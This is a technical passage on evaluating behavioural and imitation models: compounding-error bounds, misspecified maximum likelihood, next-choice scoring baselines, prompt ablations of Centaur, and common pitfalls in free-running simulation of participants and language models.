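For a long time the quadratic bound was the standard reason to distrust behaviour cloning over long horizons. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* splits the argument behind it into two steps. First, if researchers fit a model by counting its mismatches with the expert, its error rate on the expert's sessions falls as they collect more sessions, but longer sessions don't help in general because trials within a session depend on each other. Second, the reward lost in free-running simulation is at most that error rate times the horizon times the range of the total reward. Neither step can be improved in general. If every trial carries a reward, that range grows with the horizon, so the bound is quadratic in the horizon.

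The Hellinger guarantee for maximum likelihood doesn't depend on the horizon, but it requires the real process to be among the candidates. For an expert who always makes the same choice in the same situation, the model's expected total reward falls short of the expert's by at most 4R times the squared Hellinger distance between the model and the expert, where R is the range of the total reward.

The proof uses the probability that the model and the expert disagree at least once in a session. This probability is the same on the expert's path and the model's, because the two paths are identical until the first disagreement. Evidence from the expert's sessions therefore also applies to the model's.

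A model with a 1% slip rate still departs from the expert in 63% of 100-step sessions and in practically every 1,000-step session. The theorem limits the slip rate that remains after fitting. With 1,000 candidates, 1,000 sessions and a 5% risk that the guarantee fails, the chance of any disagreement in a session is at most about 8%, whether sessions have 100 trials or 10,000. The slip rate per trial must therefore be far lower in the longer sessions. Roughly, this is because a longer session gives a wrong candidate more trials on which to lose likelihood.

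People don't always make the same choice in the same situation, so the weaker guarantee for random experts applies to them. The limit on the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of sessions, rather than to the number itself. For quantities with a fixed range, such as the share of choices that go to the better option, the limit still doesn't depend on session length. For totals, such as the number of rewards in a session, it grows with session length.

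The guarantee also requires the model to use the same parameters throughout the session. If every trial has its own parameters, the number of candidates grows rapidly with the horizon, and the dependence on n returns. Most behavioural models easily meet this requirement because they use one learning rate for the whole session. The other requirement, that one of the candidates is the real process, is much harder to meet.

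*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* also reports experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, in which the researchers trained imitators on sessions of different lengths. With rewards rescaled to the same range, the gap between imitator and expert did not grow as sessions got longer, and in BeamRider it shrank slightly. Results for text generation were similar but more mixed.

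### When every candidate is wrong

Rohatgi and colleagues study the case where no candidate model exactly matches the real process. They show that a model fitted by log loss can then be further from that process than the best candidate is, by a factor that grows with the horizon.

An appendix contains the example that proves it, in abstract symbols. In behavioural terms, imagine sessions of 100 choices between A and B, each with a screen that is grey, blue or red throughout. The participant always chooses A on grey and blue screens and always chooses B on red ones. Red is rare, at one session in 1,000, and blue accounts for 46% of sessions. There are two candidate models:

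- The red-blind model is perfect on grey and blue screens. On red screens it chooses A 99% of the time.
- The false-start model is perfect on grey and red screens. On blue screens it opens with B in a fifth of sessions and then chooses A for the rest.

In free-running simulation, the red-blind model gets 1 session in 1,000 wrong, while the false-start model gets 92 in 1,000 wrong, which is a fifth of the blue sessions.

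The next-choice score ranks them the other way round. In a red session, the red-blind model gives every real choice a probability of 1%, for a loss of 100 × ln 100 = 461 nats. This averages 0.0046 nats per trial over all sessions. The false-start model loses only ln(5/4) = 0.22 nats in each blue session, or 0.0010 per trial overall. Maximum likelihood therefore favours the false-start model, and more data only strengthens that preference.

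The general version, Proposition D.7, sets the share of blue sessions to n · ln W times the share of red ones, where W is the limit on how many times more probable a real choice can be under the real process than under a candidate model. Here W is 100. The damage from choosing the wrong model grows in proportion to n · ln W.

The example is less serious than the factor of 92 makes it seem, because the Hellinger distance counts a session with one wrong choice almost as heavily as a session with a hundred. By number of wrong trials, the two models are nearly equal, at 0.10 per session for the red-blind model and 0.09 for the false-start model. The result therefore matters for research on first choices but mostly not for research on average choice rates.

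Proposition D.8 removes the limit on W. Suppose the red-blind model favours A so strongly on red screens that it gives B a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and all the other sessions are blue. The false-start model now goes wrong in one session out of five and the red-blind model still goes wrong in only one out of 1,000, yet the next-choice score still favours the false-start model. Making red rarer and the red-blind model more confident can make this contrast as large as one likes. A behavioural model that never gives any option less than 1% keeps W at 100 or below, which rules out this extreme version.

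The same asymmetry helped the simulator that was random in 99 sessions out of 100, because log loss penalises a model heavily for giving a real session almost no probability but only lightly for often producing sessions that no participant would produce.

Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that, when W is limited and there is enough data, a model fitted with log loss does worse than the best candidate by a factor of at most about n · ln W divided by the accepted probability of failure. Their Theorem 4.7 shows that any method that fits the model one trial at a time, even if it is given the exact real process, will in some case do worse than the best candidate by a factor proportional to n.

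The theorem is weaker in practice than it sounds. Its candidate models have separate parameters for every trial, and the best of them has a squared distance from the truth of only 2⁻ⁿ. For 100 trials that is about 10⁻³⁰, which would still be negligible if multiplied by a hundred. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge this caveat and leave a stronger construction as an open problem.

A statistical method called the ρ-estimator can in principle avoid this loss. It compares candidate models on the likelihood of whole sessions and caps how much any one session can count. In the coloured-screen example, a red session would count for at most 1 instead of 461, and the method would choose the red-blind model. However, it requires too much computation for most large models.

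### Judging a model that is already fitted

Someone who receives a finished model can use only part of this theory. The quadratic bound applies to any fixed model and can be useful over short horizons. With a slip rate of 0.01% over 20 trials, for instance, it allows at most 0.04 extra errors per session. But it assumes an expert with one right choice in each situation, which most participants don't have. It is also only an upper limit, so the actual number of errors may be far smaller.

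The other results mostly concern how someone chose the model from a set of candidates. An evaluator can't rely on the horizon-free guarantee without knowing that the candidates included the real process, which is usually in doubt. However, a misspecified model doesn't necessarily drift. A slightly wrong model of a task that tolerates small errors may simulate it well enough for most purposes.

The coloured-screen example is the exception because it compares two finished models. An evaluator who ranked them by next-choice score alone would pick the one with the worse simulated sessions, and no amount of extra data would correct the ranking. None of these theorems can replace free-running simulation for finding out how far a particular model drifts.

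### Language models continuing games of rock-paper-scissors

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, ran both kinds of test on language models, using simulated players with exactly known rules. In each game, one player chose moves at random with fixed probabilities, such as 50% rock and 25% each of paper and scissors. The other copied its opponent's last move, played the move that beats it, or played the move that loses to it.

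The language model received a list of 19 possible strategies and the record of 1,000 rounds, but was not told which player used which strategy. It had to name both strategies and write the next 1,000 rounds for both players. The main test used 120 games and four models: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash with and without its reasoning mode. Wang and colleagues divided each continuation into windows of 100 rounds and checked whether every move of the reacting player followed that player's rule, given the moves the language model had generated.

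When the models were given the true history and asked only for the next move, accuracy was 93.3% for DeepSeek with reasoning, 82.5% for GPT-5, 54.2% for GPT-5-mini and 52.5% for DeepSeek without reasoning. These percentages equal 112, 99, 65 and 63 games out of 120, which suggests one scored prediction per game and therefore a margin of error of several percentage points. In games where the model had identified the player correctly, accuracy ranged from 66.7% to 97.2%.

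Wang and colleagues tracked how often a continuation kept to its rule without a single error. For the stronger models, this rate fell slightly in the early rounds and then levelled off. For the weaker models, it was mostly flat from the beginning. Models that went wrong had generally done so early. If the best model had instead slipped on 6.7% of rounds and never recovered, it would have followed the rule for about 14 rounds on average before losing it.

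The design of the task helps to explain this. The reacting player's rule depends only on the opponent's last move, and the opponent ignores everything that came before, so a wrong move by the reacting player does not change the right move in the next round. Starting with a wrong idea of the rule can spoil a whole continuation, but it produces a steady error rate instead of a growing one.

The models often misidentified the players, although a simple maximum-likelihood calculation on the same record identified every player correctly from either 100 or 1,000 rounds. In the continuation test, DeepSeek with reasoning identified both players in 78% of games, GPT-5 in 56%, GPT-5-mini in 26% and DeepSeek without reasoning in 18%.

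Many of the wrong answers would have passed a check of move frequencies. Of 282 strategies that the models got wrong, 41.8% had move frequencies within 0.02 of the target in total variation distance, and 62.1% were within 0.10. If an opponent plays all three moves equally often, a player who copies the opponent's last move, one who beats it and one who ignores it can all play rock a third of the time, and they differ only in how their moves depend on the previous round.

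In a follow-up with DeepSeek's reasoning mode, by contrast, the move frequencies of the continuations could drift further from those of the original record as the run went on, while rule-following stayed stable. For example, if the generated opponent plays too much rock, a player who faithfully copies it will too. So whether errors seem to grow depends partly on what the researcher measures.

The follow-up also included rules that depend on the previous two rounds, such as playing the move that is missing from the opponent's last two. The model still identified most of these players and got most single moves right, but it completed fewer windows without an error. In a separate one-player test with sequences of three letters, most models coped when the next letter depended on up to four earlier letters and did much worse when it depended on eight. Including the transition probabilities in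 the prompt did not reliably help.

### Where errors do build up

In other free-running tests, errors clearly grow. *CTE-Bench* (2026) has language models simulate a piece of software by predicting its response to each of 40 calls in a row. Software keeps a record of earlier calls, so one wrong response can corrupt the ones that follow. In the median scenario the first wrong response came at call 2 or 3, and at most 9.8% of scenarios were still exact after ten calls. On the benchmark's measure of single-call accuracy, the best model fell from 66.9% over the first ten calls to 53.6% over the last twenty, and the weakest fell from 40.4% to 24.4%.

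Part of that fall may occur because later calls are harder to predict, even from a true record. The first mistake typically came at call 3, so a model that never recovered would get almost nothing right by call 21, but the best model still got more than half right.

*Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (2026) measures the growth more directly, using a model that generates the stream of messages in a financial market. The paper has the model continue 4,096 stretches of real data and compares the generated messages with the true continuations at each position. The divergence was 3.1 times as large in the last 25 messages as in the first 25. The divergence stayed flat when both sets of messages were real, so the growth came from the model rather than the length of the sequence.

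## Scoring next-choice prediction against the right baselines

Next-choice prediction is quick to run and scores every model on the same scale, but it can't replace free-running simulation. How much a researcher learns from it depends on which data they held out of the fitting, how they averaged the scores, and which simpler models they used as baselines.

### What to hold out

A model with enough parameters can fit any record. Wilson and Collins give the extreme case of a model with one parameter per trial, set to whatever the participant chose. It gets a perfect score of 0 but predicts nothing about any other session. Researchers usually guard against this by fitting the model on some of the data and scoring it on the rest.

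A researcher can test whether the parameters that describe a person early in a session still describe them later by fitting the first 80 trials and scoring the last 20. Holding out trials from the middle of the session is riskier because later choices carry information about the held-out ones. Suppose someone choosing between two options repeats their previous choice 90% of the time. No model that predicts from the past alone can average a log loss below 0.325 nats per trial. But the choices on either side of a trial agree 82% of the time, and when they agree, the choice between them is the same 98.8% of the time. A model that knows both neighbours can average 0.179 nats.

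Researchers can accidentally give a model information about the choice it is predicting if they estimate a drifting learning rate, or a separate preference for each block, from the whole session and then score trials in that session. With real participants nobody knows the noise ceiling, so the inflated score looks like evidence of a good model. Fitting and predicting from earlier trials only prevents this.

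Holding out whole people tests whether patterns learned from some participants carry over to others, but not whether the model responds to the task. In the worked example, the swap always comes after trial 50. A table that predicts A with probability 0.9 up to trial 50 and 0.1 afterwards would reach the noise ceiling of 0.325 on every new person without using the rewards. If the swap moved to trial 30, the same table would score 0.677, barely better than guessing.

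Only testing on held-out experiments, or at least on new versions of the task, exposes this kind of model. *S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026), a benchmark of decision models on 24 cognitive tasks, labels some scores as in-distribution because one of the models, Minitaur, had trained on other participants from the same experiments.

### Averages, sums and zeros

On the idealised person, the repetition model beats the reward-following model by 0.012 nats per trial, or 1.15 nats per session. Over 50 sessions the difference adds up to about 58 nats, which is very strong evidence for that ranking. A report should give both the total, which shows how sure a researcher can be about the ranking, and the average per trial, which shows how far apart the models are.

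An average score also depends on how it is weighted. Suppose one participant completes 300 trials with a score of 0.30 and another completes 30 with a score of 0.69. The average is 0.34 if every trial counts equally and 0.50 if every person does. Averaging over experiments can also hide large differences between them. The published Centaur score for the "horizon task", a choice between two slot machines, is 0.40 and covers five experiments. When Oh and Gobet rescored them separately, the results ranged from 0.15 to 0.58.

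If a model gives zero probability to even one response that occurs, its score becomes infinite, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Hou found that the software for one model, Laya, rounded probabilities to four decimals and so gave zero probability to 192 of 108,248 real responses in one task, which made its score infinite. Without the rounding, the score would have been at least 2.48, still worse than the 2.04 for uniform guessing. Researchers can avoid the problem by setting a minimum probability before they see the results and reporting it.

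### Why information criteria share the limits of the likelihood

When holding out data is impractical, researchers often score a model on the data they fitted and subtract a penalty for its parameters. The Bayesian information criterion, which Wilson and Collins use, is

BIC = −2 ln L + k · ln T

where L is the probability the fitted model gives to the whole record, k is the number of parameters and T is the number of trials. Lower is better. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) replaces k · ln T with 2k. Leave-one-out cross-validation drops one trial at a time, refits the model and scores the missing trial.

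All three methods correct for overfitting, but they still start from the probability of each real choice given the real history. For one session of the worked example, the average BIC is about 99.8 for the repetition model and about 119.1 for win-stay/lose-switch. Each model has one parameter, so the penalties are equal and the ranking is the same as before. None of these methods penalises a model for ignoring rewards.

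The penalty can also pick the wrong model. Wilson and Collins generated 1,000-trial sessions from five known models and used BIC to choose among the same five. One of the models combined reward learning with a tendency to repeat recent choices. BIC picked this model for only 30% of the sessions the model had generated when choices were noisy, and for 72% when there was less noise. Researchers can run the same check on their own candidate models before trusting the one BIC selects.

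### Which baselines to report

A useful report gives scores for guessing, fixed choice frequencies, the repetition model and a regression on recent choices, along with an estimate of the noise ceiling. The table adds the missing baselines to the worked example. Its last column shows how much of the gap between guessing (0.693) and the true process (0.325) each model closes.

| Model | Uses rewards | Next-choice score (nats) | Share of the gap closed |
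|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | No | 0.693 | 0% |
| Fixed choice frequencies | No | 0.693 | 0% |
| Win-stay/lose-switch | Yes | 0.578 | 31% |
| Reward-following, fitted to a noisier group | Yes | 0.493 | 54% |
| Repetition | No | 0.481 | 58% |
| Repetition, with separate rates after reward and no reward | Yes | 0.453 | 65% |
| Logistic regression on the last two choices | No | 0.425 | 73% |
| The person's own process | – | 0.325 | 100% |

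The repetition model closes 58% of the gap while ignoring rewards, and a regression on the last two choices closes 73%. Win-stay/lose-switch beats guessing by 0.115 nats, which would look like a solid gain if guessing were the only baseline, but it is 0.153 nats worse than the regression. The regression's better score doesn't make it a better account of the person, since it would never reverse on its own.

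A researcher can test whether rewards help predict choices by adding them to a baseline that already includes the choice history. In the table, letting the repetition rate depend on the last reward improves the score from 0.481 to 0.453. The gain of 0.028 is how much knowing the last reward improves prediction when the last choice is already known.

A baseline that uses fixed choice frequencies does no better than guessing here because the person chooses A and B equally often over the session. It is more useful when one response dominates. In the Columbia card task, participants can turn over many cards in a round but can stop only once, so a model that nearly always predicts another card will easily beat guessing.

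Comparing a model with a strong reference is just as important as comparing it with guessing. For the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the sorting rule changes without warning, Hou reports a score of 1.386 for guessing and 0.840 for a task-specific reference. Five of the seven open models predicted people's choices worse than guessing did. The best of them, Minitaur, scored 1.344, about 8% of the way from guessing to the reference.

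### Estimating the noise ceiling

Without a noise ceiling, scores on different datasets aren't comparable. Wilson and Collins simulated one learner that saw the picture shown on each trial and one that didn't, then scored both with a model that uses the picture. The model gave higher probabilities to the choices of the learner that couldn't see the picture, because that learner chose less randomly.

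Researchers can rarely measure the ceiling by putting people in the same situation again, because after a few trials hardly any two histories are alike. Instead, they can train a flexible model on a lot of data. The true ceiling must be at least as good as that model's score on held-out people.

To test this substitute, Oh and Gobet fine-tuned fourteen language models, from 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on Psych-101, the collection of experiments used to train Centaur. They scored the models on held-out participants from those experiments and on 18 new experiments from a later collection, Psych-201.

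The main comparison uses eight models from two families that could hold nearly all of each session in memory. Some of the others had shorter memories and lost up to 39.6% of trials, so their task was partly different.

On familiar experiments, the eight models scored between 0.509 and 0.537. A rerun of Centaur, which has 70 billion parameters, scored 0.524, within this range. Fine-tuning improved scores by 0.188 on average, while going from the smallest to the largest model in a family improved them by only about 0.02.

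On the new experiments, the same eight models ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, and the largest in each family was clearly the best. A researcher who had held out only people, not experiments, would have concluded that size hardly matters. All fourteen fine-tuned models beat the best untuned one on familiar experiments, but only three did on new ones.

Oh and Gobet propose using such models to estimate noise ceilings for the kinds of experiment they trained on. The narrow band of scores on familiar experiments is consistent with a ceiling but doesn't prove there is one. All eight models learned from the same data by the same method, and Oh and Gobet acknowledge that the method may have missed structure in the choices. The last doubling of the training set also still improved the 14-billion-parameter model's score slightly, by 0.008.

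### Removing parts of the prompt

A model can score well by using information about the task or just the participant's habits. To tell which, researchers remove information from the input and score the model again.

Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur beat specialised cognitive models even when the prompt contained no psychological task. For the spatially correlated bandit, in which participants repeatedly choose among many options and nearby options have similar rewards, they removed the explanation of the task and all the feedback, leaving only the permitted responses, block markers and the participant's choices. On other tasks they kept the task in the prompt and removed the choice history, and Centaur did worse than the cognitive models.

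Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on four tasks with the instructions deleted, with everything except the choices deleted, and with the instructions replaced by an order to always answer J. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two when only the choices were left. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues. They also found that Centaur scored significantly better with the original prompt than with any altered one, so it was using some of what they removed.

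However, the cognitive models were easy to beat. The four tasks are the ones where Centaur's published scores beat theirs by the widest margins. In one, participants decide whether to plant trees in two gardens. The published cognitive model scores 0.91 on this task, worse than the 0.69 for guessing, so a model can beat it without any knowledge of people.

Oh and Gobet removed information in steps, using their eight models and 27 experiments. They measured how much of the advantage over guessing survived:

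R = (ln k − score with the altered prompt) / (ln k − score with the full prompt)

k is the number of options and ln k is the score for random guessing, so R is 1 if no predictive accuracy is lost and 0 at chance. Without instructions, R averaged 0.84. It fell to −0.12 when the stimuli and outcomes were also replaced with generic phrases such as "some points", and was −0.26 with only the choices and a list of permitted responses.

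Of the total loss in going from the full prompt to choices alone, Oh and Gobet attribute 75.7% to masking, 12.5% to removing the instructions and 11.7% to removing the trial layout.

These averages hide large differences between experiments. With choices alone, the eight models stayed at or above chance in 20 of the 27. Oh and Gobet also ran Centaur through the same steps, and a few of its scores show the range:

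| Experiment | Guessing | Centaur, full prompt | Centaur, choices only | Published cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa gambling task | 1.39 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.16 |
| Spatially correlated bandit | 3.40 | 1.82 | 2.62 | 2.76 |
| Garden task | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Choice between options with several attributes | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| Instrumental learning | 0.69 | 0.50 | 2.01 | 0.50 |

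Centaur's mean R with choices alone, calculated from its scores on all 27 experiments, is also about −0.26. The median is about 0.25 with choices alone and about 0.47 with masked content. Instrumental learning accounts for nearly all of the negative mean, because R divides by the full prompt's margin over guessing, which is only 0.19 there.

So the studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Choice history predicts the next choice well in gambling and bandit tasks, where people tend to stay with an option, but it doesn't help when the right answer depends on what is on the screen. The 75.7% figure is therefore a poor guide to any particular experiment.

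### What removal can show without simulation

If a model's score gets worse when researchers remove something from the prompt, its predictions depended on what was removed, provided the model can still interpret the altered prompt. Scores worse than chance suggest that sometimes it couldn't, because a well-calibrated model that merely lacked information would fall back towards guessing. Centaur's score of 2.01 on instrumental learning means that it typically gave the real choice a probability of 0.13 when there were only two options. In two experiments, Oh and Gobet's models predicted better with the trial descriptions removed than with generic phrases in their place. Oh and Gobet suggest that the models may have treated "some points" as a real value.

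If the score holds up when information is removed from the prompt, the remaining information is enough to reach that score, but the model may still have used the rest when it had the full prompt. A model trained on choice history alone, such as the regression in the table of baselines, is a better measure of how well choice history can predict the next choice, because it is tested on the same kind of input it was trained on.

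Shuffling the earlier trials avoids the problem of missing text. Oh and Gobet tried this on a task in which people pick the odd one out of three objects, and each set of three is independent of the others. The fine-tuned models' predictions barely changed across 50 random orders. Order did affect their predictions, as it should, in a task where each offer depended on the participant's previous answer. This is good evidence that the models had learned something about how each task works, though it comes from only two experiments.

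All of these tests use a participant's recorded choices, so they can show which information a model uses but not how it behaves when it responds to its own earlier choices.

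## Running a free-running simulation

The loop of choice, outcome and update in a free-running simulation is simple to program. Most errors come from the decisions around it, and several of these errors produce output that looks reasonable.

### Rebuilding the task

The simulated task needs the same settings as the real one, including the number of trials, the reward rates and when those rates change. It also has to produce an outcome for whatever the model chooses.

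If a simulation replays the rewards that the participant received, a model can look unable to reverse because of a fault in the simulated task. In the worked example, win-stay/lose-switch reverses when it runs freely. If the researcher gives it the idealised person's rewards instead, it wins on about 74% of trials whichever option it picks. The rewards then carry no information about which option is better, so the model chooses A on 50% of trials throughout.

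A safer method is to draw an outcome for every option on every trial before the session starts, and reveal only the outcome of the option the model picks. Two models can then face the same list of outcomes, so neither gets a luckier list. If the original experiment used a fixed schedule of outcomes for each option, the researcher can use that schedule in the same way.

The way a simulation generates outcomes also matters. In *Contextual modulation of value signals in reward and punishment learning*, Palminteri, Khamassi and colleagues (2015) had 28 people choose between pairs of symbols that could win or lose them 50 cents. In some conditions, participants also saw what the other symbol would have paid. The two outcomes were independent, so they matched on 37.5% of trials. If a simulation made one outcome the opposite of the other, the model would receive one random draw per trial instead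 of two, and so less information than the participants had.

### Parameters and starting state

To check a fitted model, researchers usually simulate each participant with their own best-fitting parameters. Giving everyone the group average is quicker, but it erases the differences between people and can shift the group's average behaviour. Suppose one person has a softmax β of 1 and another has a β of 9, and both face two options whose values differ by 0.4. The first picks the better option 60% of the time and the second 97%, for an average of 79%. If both are simulated with the average β of 5, each picks it 88% of the time.

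A few extreme fits can also distort a group average. Palminteri and colleagues fitted the same learning model twice. The mean β was 17.4 when they used maximum likelihood and 11.4 when they added assumptions that made extreme values unlikely. The standard error of the first mean was 5.92, which for 28 people implies a standard deviation of about 31. Since β can't be negative, a few participants must have had very high values. These values do little harm when each participant is simulated with their own β, because very large values all lead to nearly the same behaviour. But if every simulated participant is given the group average, their choices will be too consistent.

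Best-fitting values are single estimates, so a researcher can instead draw values from the posterior, the distribution of parameter values that remain plausible given a participant's data. Drawing new values for each run lets the simulated sessions reflect uncertainty about the parameters, which can be large when sessions are short. The researcher should draw all the parameters together, because a change in one can offset a change in another, and separate draws may produce combinations that don't fit any participant. To simulate new people, for example to pilot an experiment, the researcher needs to draw from the distribution of parameters across people.

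The simulation should start from the same state as the fitting did. With α = 0.5, β = 2.5 and starting values of 0.5, the Q-learning model repeats its first choice with probability 0.65 if that choice was rewarded and 0.35 if it was not. With starting values of 0, these probabilities are 0.78 and 0.50. Researchers who fit with one starting value and simulate with another will therefore get the early trials wrong. There is no standard value, as Wilson and Collins start at 0 in one example and 0.5 in another.

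In the second of those examples, the simulated learner plays ten separate pairs of slot machines and resets its values before each one. Without the reset, it would carry old preferences over to new machines. But participants who have practised the same task don't begin as novices, so a simulation that starts from reset values would ignore what they had learned.

Some experiments fix the first few choices so that all participants start with the same information. The simulation should enter those choices and their outcomes into the model's history and let the model learn from them, but not count them as the model's own choices. If the model chose freely on those trials, it would reach the later ones with different information from the participants.

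### Sampling or taking the likeliest choice

On each trial, the simulation should draw a choice at random using the model's probabilities. Always choosing the most likely option simulates a different model, as the worked example shows.

| Model | Rate for A when sampling, before and after the swap | Rate for A when taking the likeliest choice |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50%, with no switches in any run |
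| Reward-following | 65%, 35% | 100%, 0% |
| Win-stay/lose-switch | 64%, 36% | 79%, 21% |

The idealised person's rates were 90% and 10%, so always taking the most likely choice makes win-stay/lose-switch look like a better account of this person than it is. The usual warning sign is that runs with the same first choice and outcomes are identical, and simulated sessions vary much less than real ones. Setting a language model's temperature to zero has this effect, while a temperature of 1 samples from the model's own probabilities.

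*ForSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) simulates traffic in which a car has several candidate paths at each step, each with a confidence score. Chen and colleagues argue that if every run follows the highest-scoring path at each step, the runs converge on one dominant way of driving, even if they started differently. Their method instead picks the candidate closest to the path that run started on.

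El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) show in *Physics of Agents* when taking the most likely choice is useful. They put groups of 32 language-model agents, each with its own persona or area of expertise, into networks of friendly and unfriendly ties. The agents voted on a mathematical or political question and exchanged messages for eight rounds. El and colleagues then fitted a simple rule that gives the probability of each agent's next opinion from its neighbours' current opinions and its own leaning.

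They first tested how well the rule could follow a particular group. They started it from the group's real initial opinions and took the most likely opinion for every agent in every round, because random draws would have added noise that no predictor could match. They scored it by balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to agents who changed their opinion and agents who kept it. The rule scored 75–86% when predicting one round ahead from the real opinions and 61–77% when running freely. A baseline that assumed nobody ever changed their mind scored 50% one round ahead and 53–65% when running freely, so the rule's lead shrank from at least 25 percentage points to between 4 and 13.

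El and colleagues then tested whether the rule produced a realistic mix of outcomes, such as groups that kept their majority, reversed it or stayed split. They compared the shares of each outcome because the real groups were only partly predictable. Four runs of each group with the same personas, network and question often ended differently. In the simulation, they sampled every opinion. The simulated shares differed from the real ones by about 3 percentage points on average for mathematical questions and 5 for political ones, though individual simulated agents changed sides too often.

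Even when the aim is to follow one group, picking the most likely opinion in each round does not always give the model's best guess about where the group will be later. Suppose an agent at opinion A stays there with probability 0.6, and an agent at opinion B stays with probability 0.99. If the simulation always picks the most likely opinion, an agent that starts at A stays there forever, but if it samples opinions instead, the agent is at B after two rounds in about 64% of runs. A researcher who wants the best guess for each round can sample many runs and take the most common opinion in that round.

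### Runs, seeds and stopping rules

Simulating only one session per participant gives noisy results. Over the 50 trials before the swap, the reward-following model's rate of choosing A varies between sessions with a standard deviation of 6.7 percentage points. The average across 28 simulated participants therefore has a standard error of 1.3 points, so it can easily differ from the model's true rate by two points.

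Researchers can reduce this problem by simulating the whole experiment several hundred times, with the same number of participants and trials as the original, and checking where the real result falls among the simulated ones. Averaging many runs for each person works for drawing a smooth learning curve, but it removes the variation between sessions. The average of 1,000 sessions has a standard deviation of 0.2 points, compared with 6.7 for a single session, so simulated participants would look far more alike than real ones.

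Researchers should also save the random seed, the number that starts a program's random-number generator, so that they can reproduce any odd session. A program that resets to the same seed for every participant gives them all the same sequence of random numbers. The average learning curve then has bumps that don't smooth out as the researcher adds participants. Language models that run on a company's servers may give different replies even with the same seed, so saving every prompt and reply is also worthwhile.

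Each run should use the same stopping rule as a real session. In Steinke, Lange and Kopp's *Parallel model-based and model-free reinforcement learning for card sorting performance* (2020), 375 people sorted cards by colour, shape or number, using feedback to learn which sorting rule was correct. The correct rule changed only after at least two correct sorts in a row. The session ended after 41 changes or 250 trials, and people took 168 trials on average. Even if two correct sorts always triggered a change, a model that picked one of the three rules at random would need an average of 12 trials per change and reach only about 21 changes in 250 trials. This weakness would be much harder to see if the researcher stopped every run at 168 trials, or changed the correct rule whenever it had changed for a participant.

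The program also needs a way to handle responses that the task doesn't allow or the model can't produce. Steinke and colleagues left out the 0.54% of trials on which people picked a card that matched on none of the three features, because one of their models gave such responses zero probability. In a free run, that model would never make this mistake, while the others sometimes would.

Language models sometimes reply with text that isn't one of the options. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.5, B a probability of 0.3, and other text the remaining 0.2. If the program prompts the model again until it gets a valid reply, the simulation chooses A 62.5% of the time and B 37.5%. If it counts every invalid reply as B, it chooses each 50% of the time, and the preference for A is lost. Either way, researchers should report how often the replies were invalid, since frequent failures mean that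 the model can't complete the task by itself.

### Predictions from the record reported as simulations

The most common mistake is probably to compute each choice from the participant's recorded history and report the results as a simulation. This mistake made the repetition model appear to reverse in the worked example.

A reader could easily mistake the simulations in the 2015 study by Palminteri and colleagues for free-running ones. The study compared two accounts of how people learn from gains and losses. In the "absolute" model, the learner values each symbol by what it pays. In the "relative" model, the learner compares each payment with what that pair of symbols usually pays, so avoiding a loss counts as a success. Under the heading "Model simulation analyses", the researchers describe an analysis of the models' "generative performance". They then explain that they computed choice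 probabilities trial by trial "in the individual history of choices and outcomes", so the models never learned from their own choices.

When people saw only the outcome of their own choice, they chose correctly on 73% of trials with gains and 74% with losses. The absolute model predicted 75% and 70%, and the relative model 74% and 72%. The absolute model predicted a gap between gains and losses that people didn't show, even when it was given their real histories, which is good evidence against it. The relative model's success is weaker evidence, because its predictions depended partly on the participants' own choices and outcomes. A free run might have produced the same rates, but this analysis doesn't test that.

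In the study's second test, which came after learning, participants chose between all possible pairs of symbols without feedback. Neither model has outcomes to learn from in this test, so earlier choices can't affect later ones and feeding in the real choices makes no difference. People chose a symbol that usually avoided a loss 61% of the time, and a symbol that rarely won 40% of the time, although the second was worth more. The relative model predicted 62% and 38%, while the absolute model predicted 37% and 66%. This is much stronger support for the relative model, but the symbols' values at the start of the test still came from the participants' recorded learning. In a fully free-running simulation, the model would first learn from its own choices and then be run on the test.

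The card-sorting study is harder to classify because it samples responses. Steinke and colleagues write that they simulated "individual card sorting behavior" with the "post-hoc absolute fit method", which they take from *Absolute performance of reinforcement-learning models for the Iowa Gambling Task* (2014). Their methods section describes it as making "one-trial-ahead predictions". For each participant, they drew parameters from the posterior and sampled a response on each trial, given the participant's real responses and feedback on all earlier trials. They repeated this 1,000 times and averaged the error rates.

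The aim was to explain why people are less likely to stick with a rule after negative feedback when doing so would mean pressing the same key again. Only the two models that learned about both rules and keys reproduced this pattern. The method suits this question fairly well because the pattern concerns choices on the trial right after negative feedback. It can't show whether the models would complete 41 rule changes, or how many trials they would need, because every model received the participant's own sequence of rule changes, however badly it would have sorted the cards by itself.

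Steinke and colleagues ran this check because a model can predict well without reproducing the behaviour of interest, as Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin had argued in 2017. That was the right reason to run it, but readers can't tell from the word "simulated" which procedure Steinke and colleagues used.

| Wording in a methods section | Procedure |
|---|---|
| One-trial-ahead or one-step-ahead prediction | Recorded history |
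| Choice probabilities given each participant's past choices and outcomes | Recorded history |
| Model yoked to the participants' choices | Recorded history |
| Outcomes drawn for the model's own choices | Free-running |
| Rolled out from the first observed state | Free-running |
| Simulated with the best-fitting parameters | Could be either |

If a paper's wording is unclear, the code usually shows whether the simulation was free-running. A free-running program has to generate an outcome for each of the model's choices, and the learning rule has to use that choice and outcome. If the learning rule reads its choices from the data file, the program is using the recorded history. In a task like card sorting, it also suggests recorded history if the simulated sessions all have exactly the same lengths as the real ones.

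Researchers can also test their program by running the repetition model through it. If the model reverses after the swap, the program is feeding it real choices.

A model that predicts choices well from recorded histories can also perform too well when it runs freely. Wilson and Collins found this with their learner that couldn't see the picture shown on each trial. The model that uses the pictures predicted this learner's choices well, but when they ran it freely with the fitted parameters, it learned the task much better than the learner had, which ruled it out.

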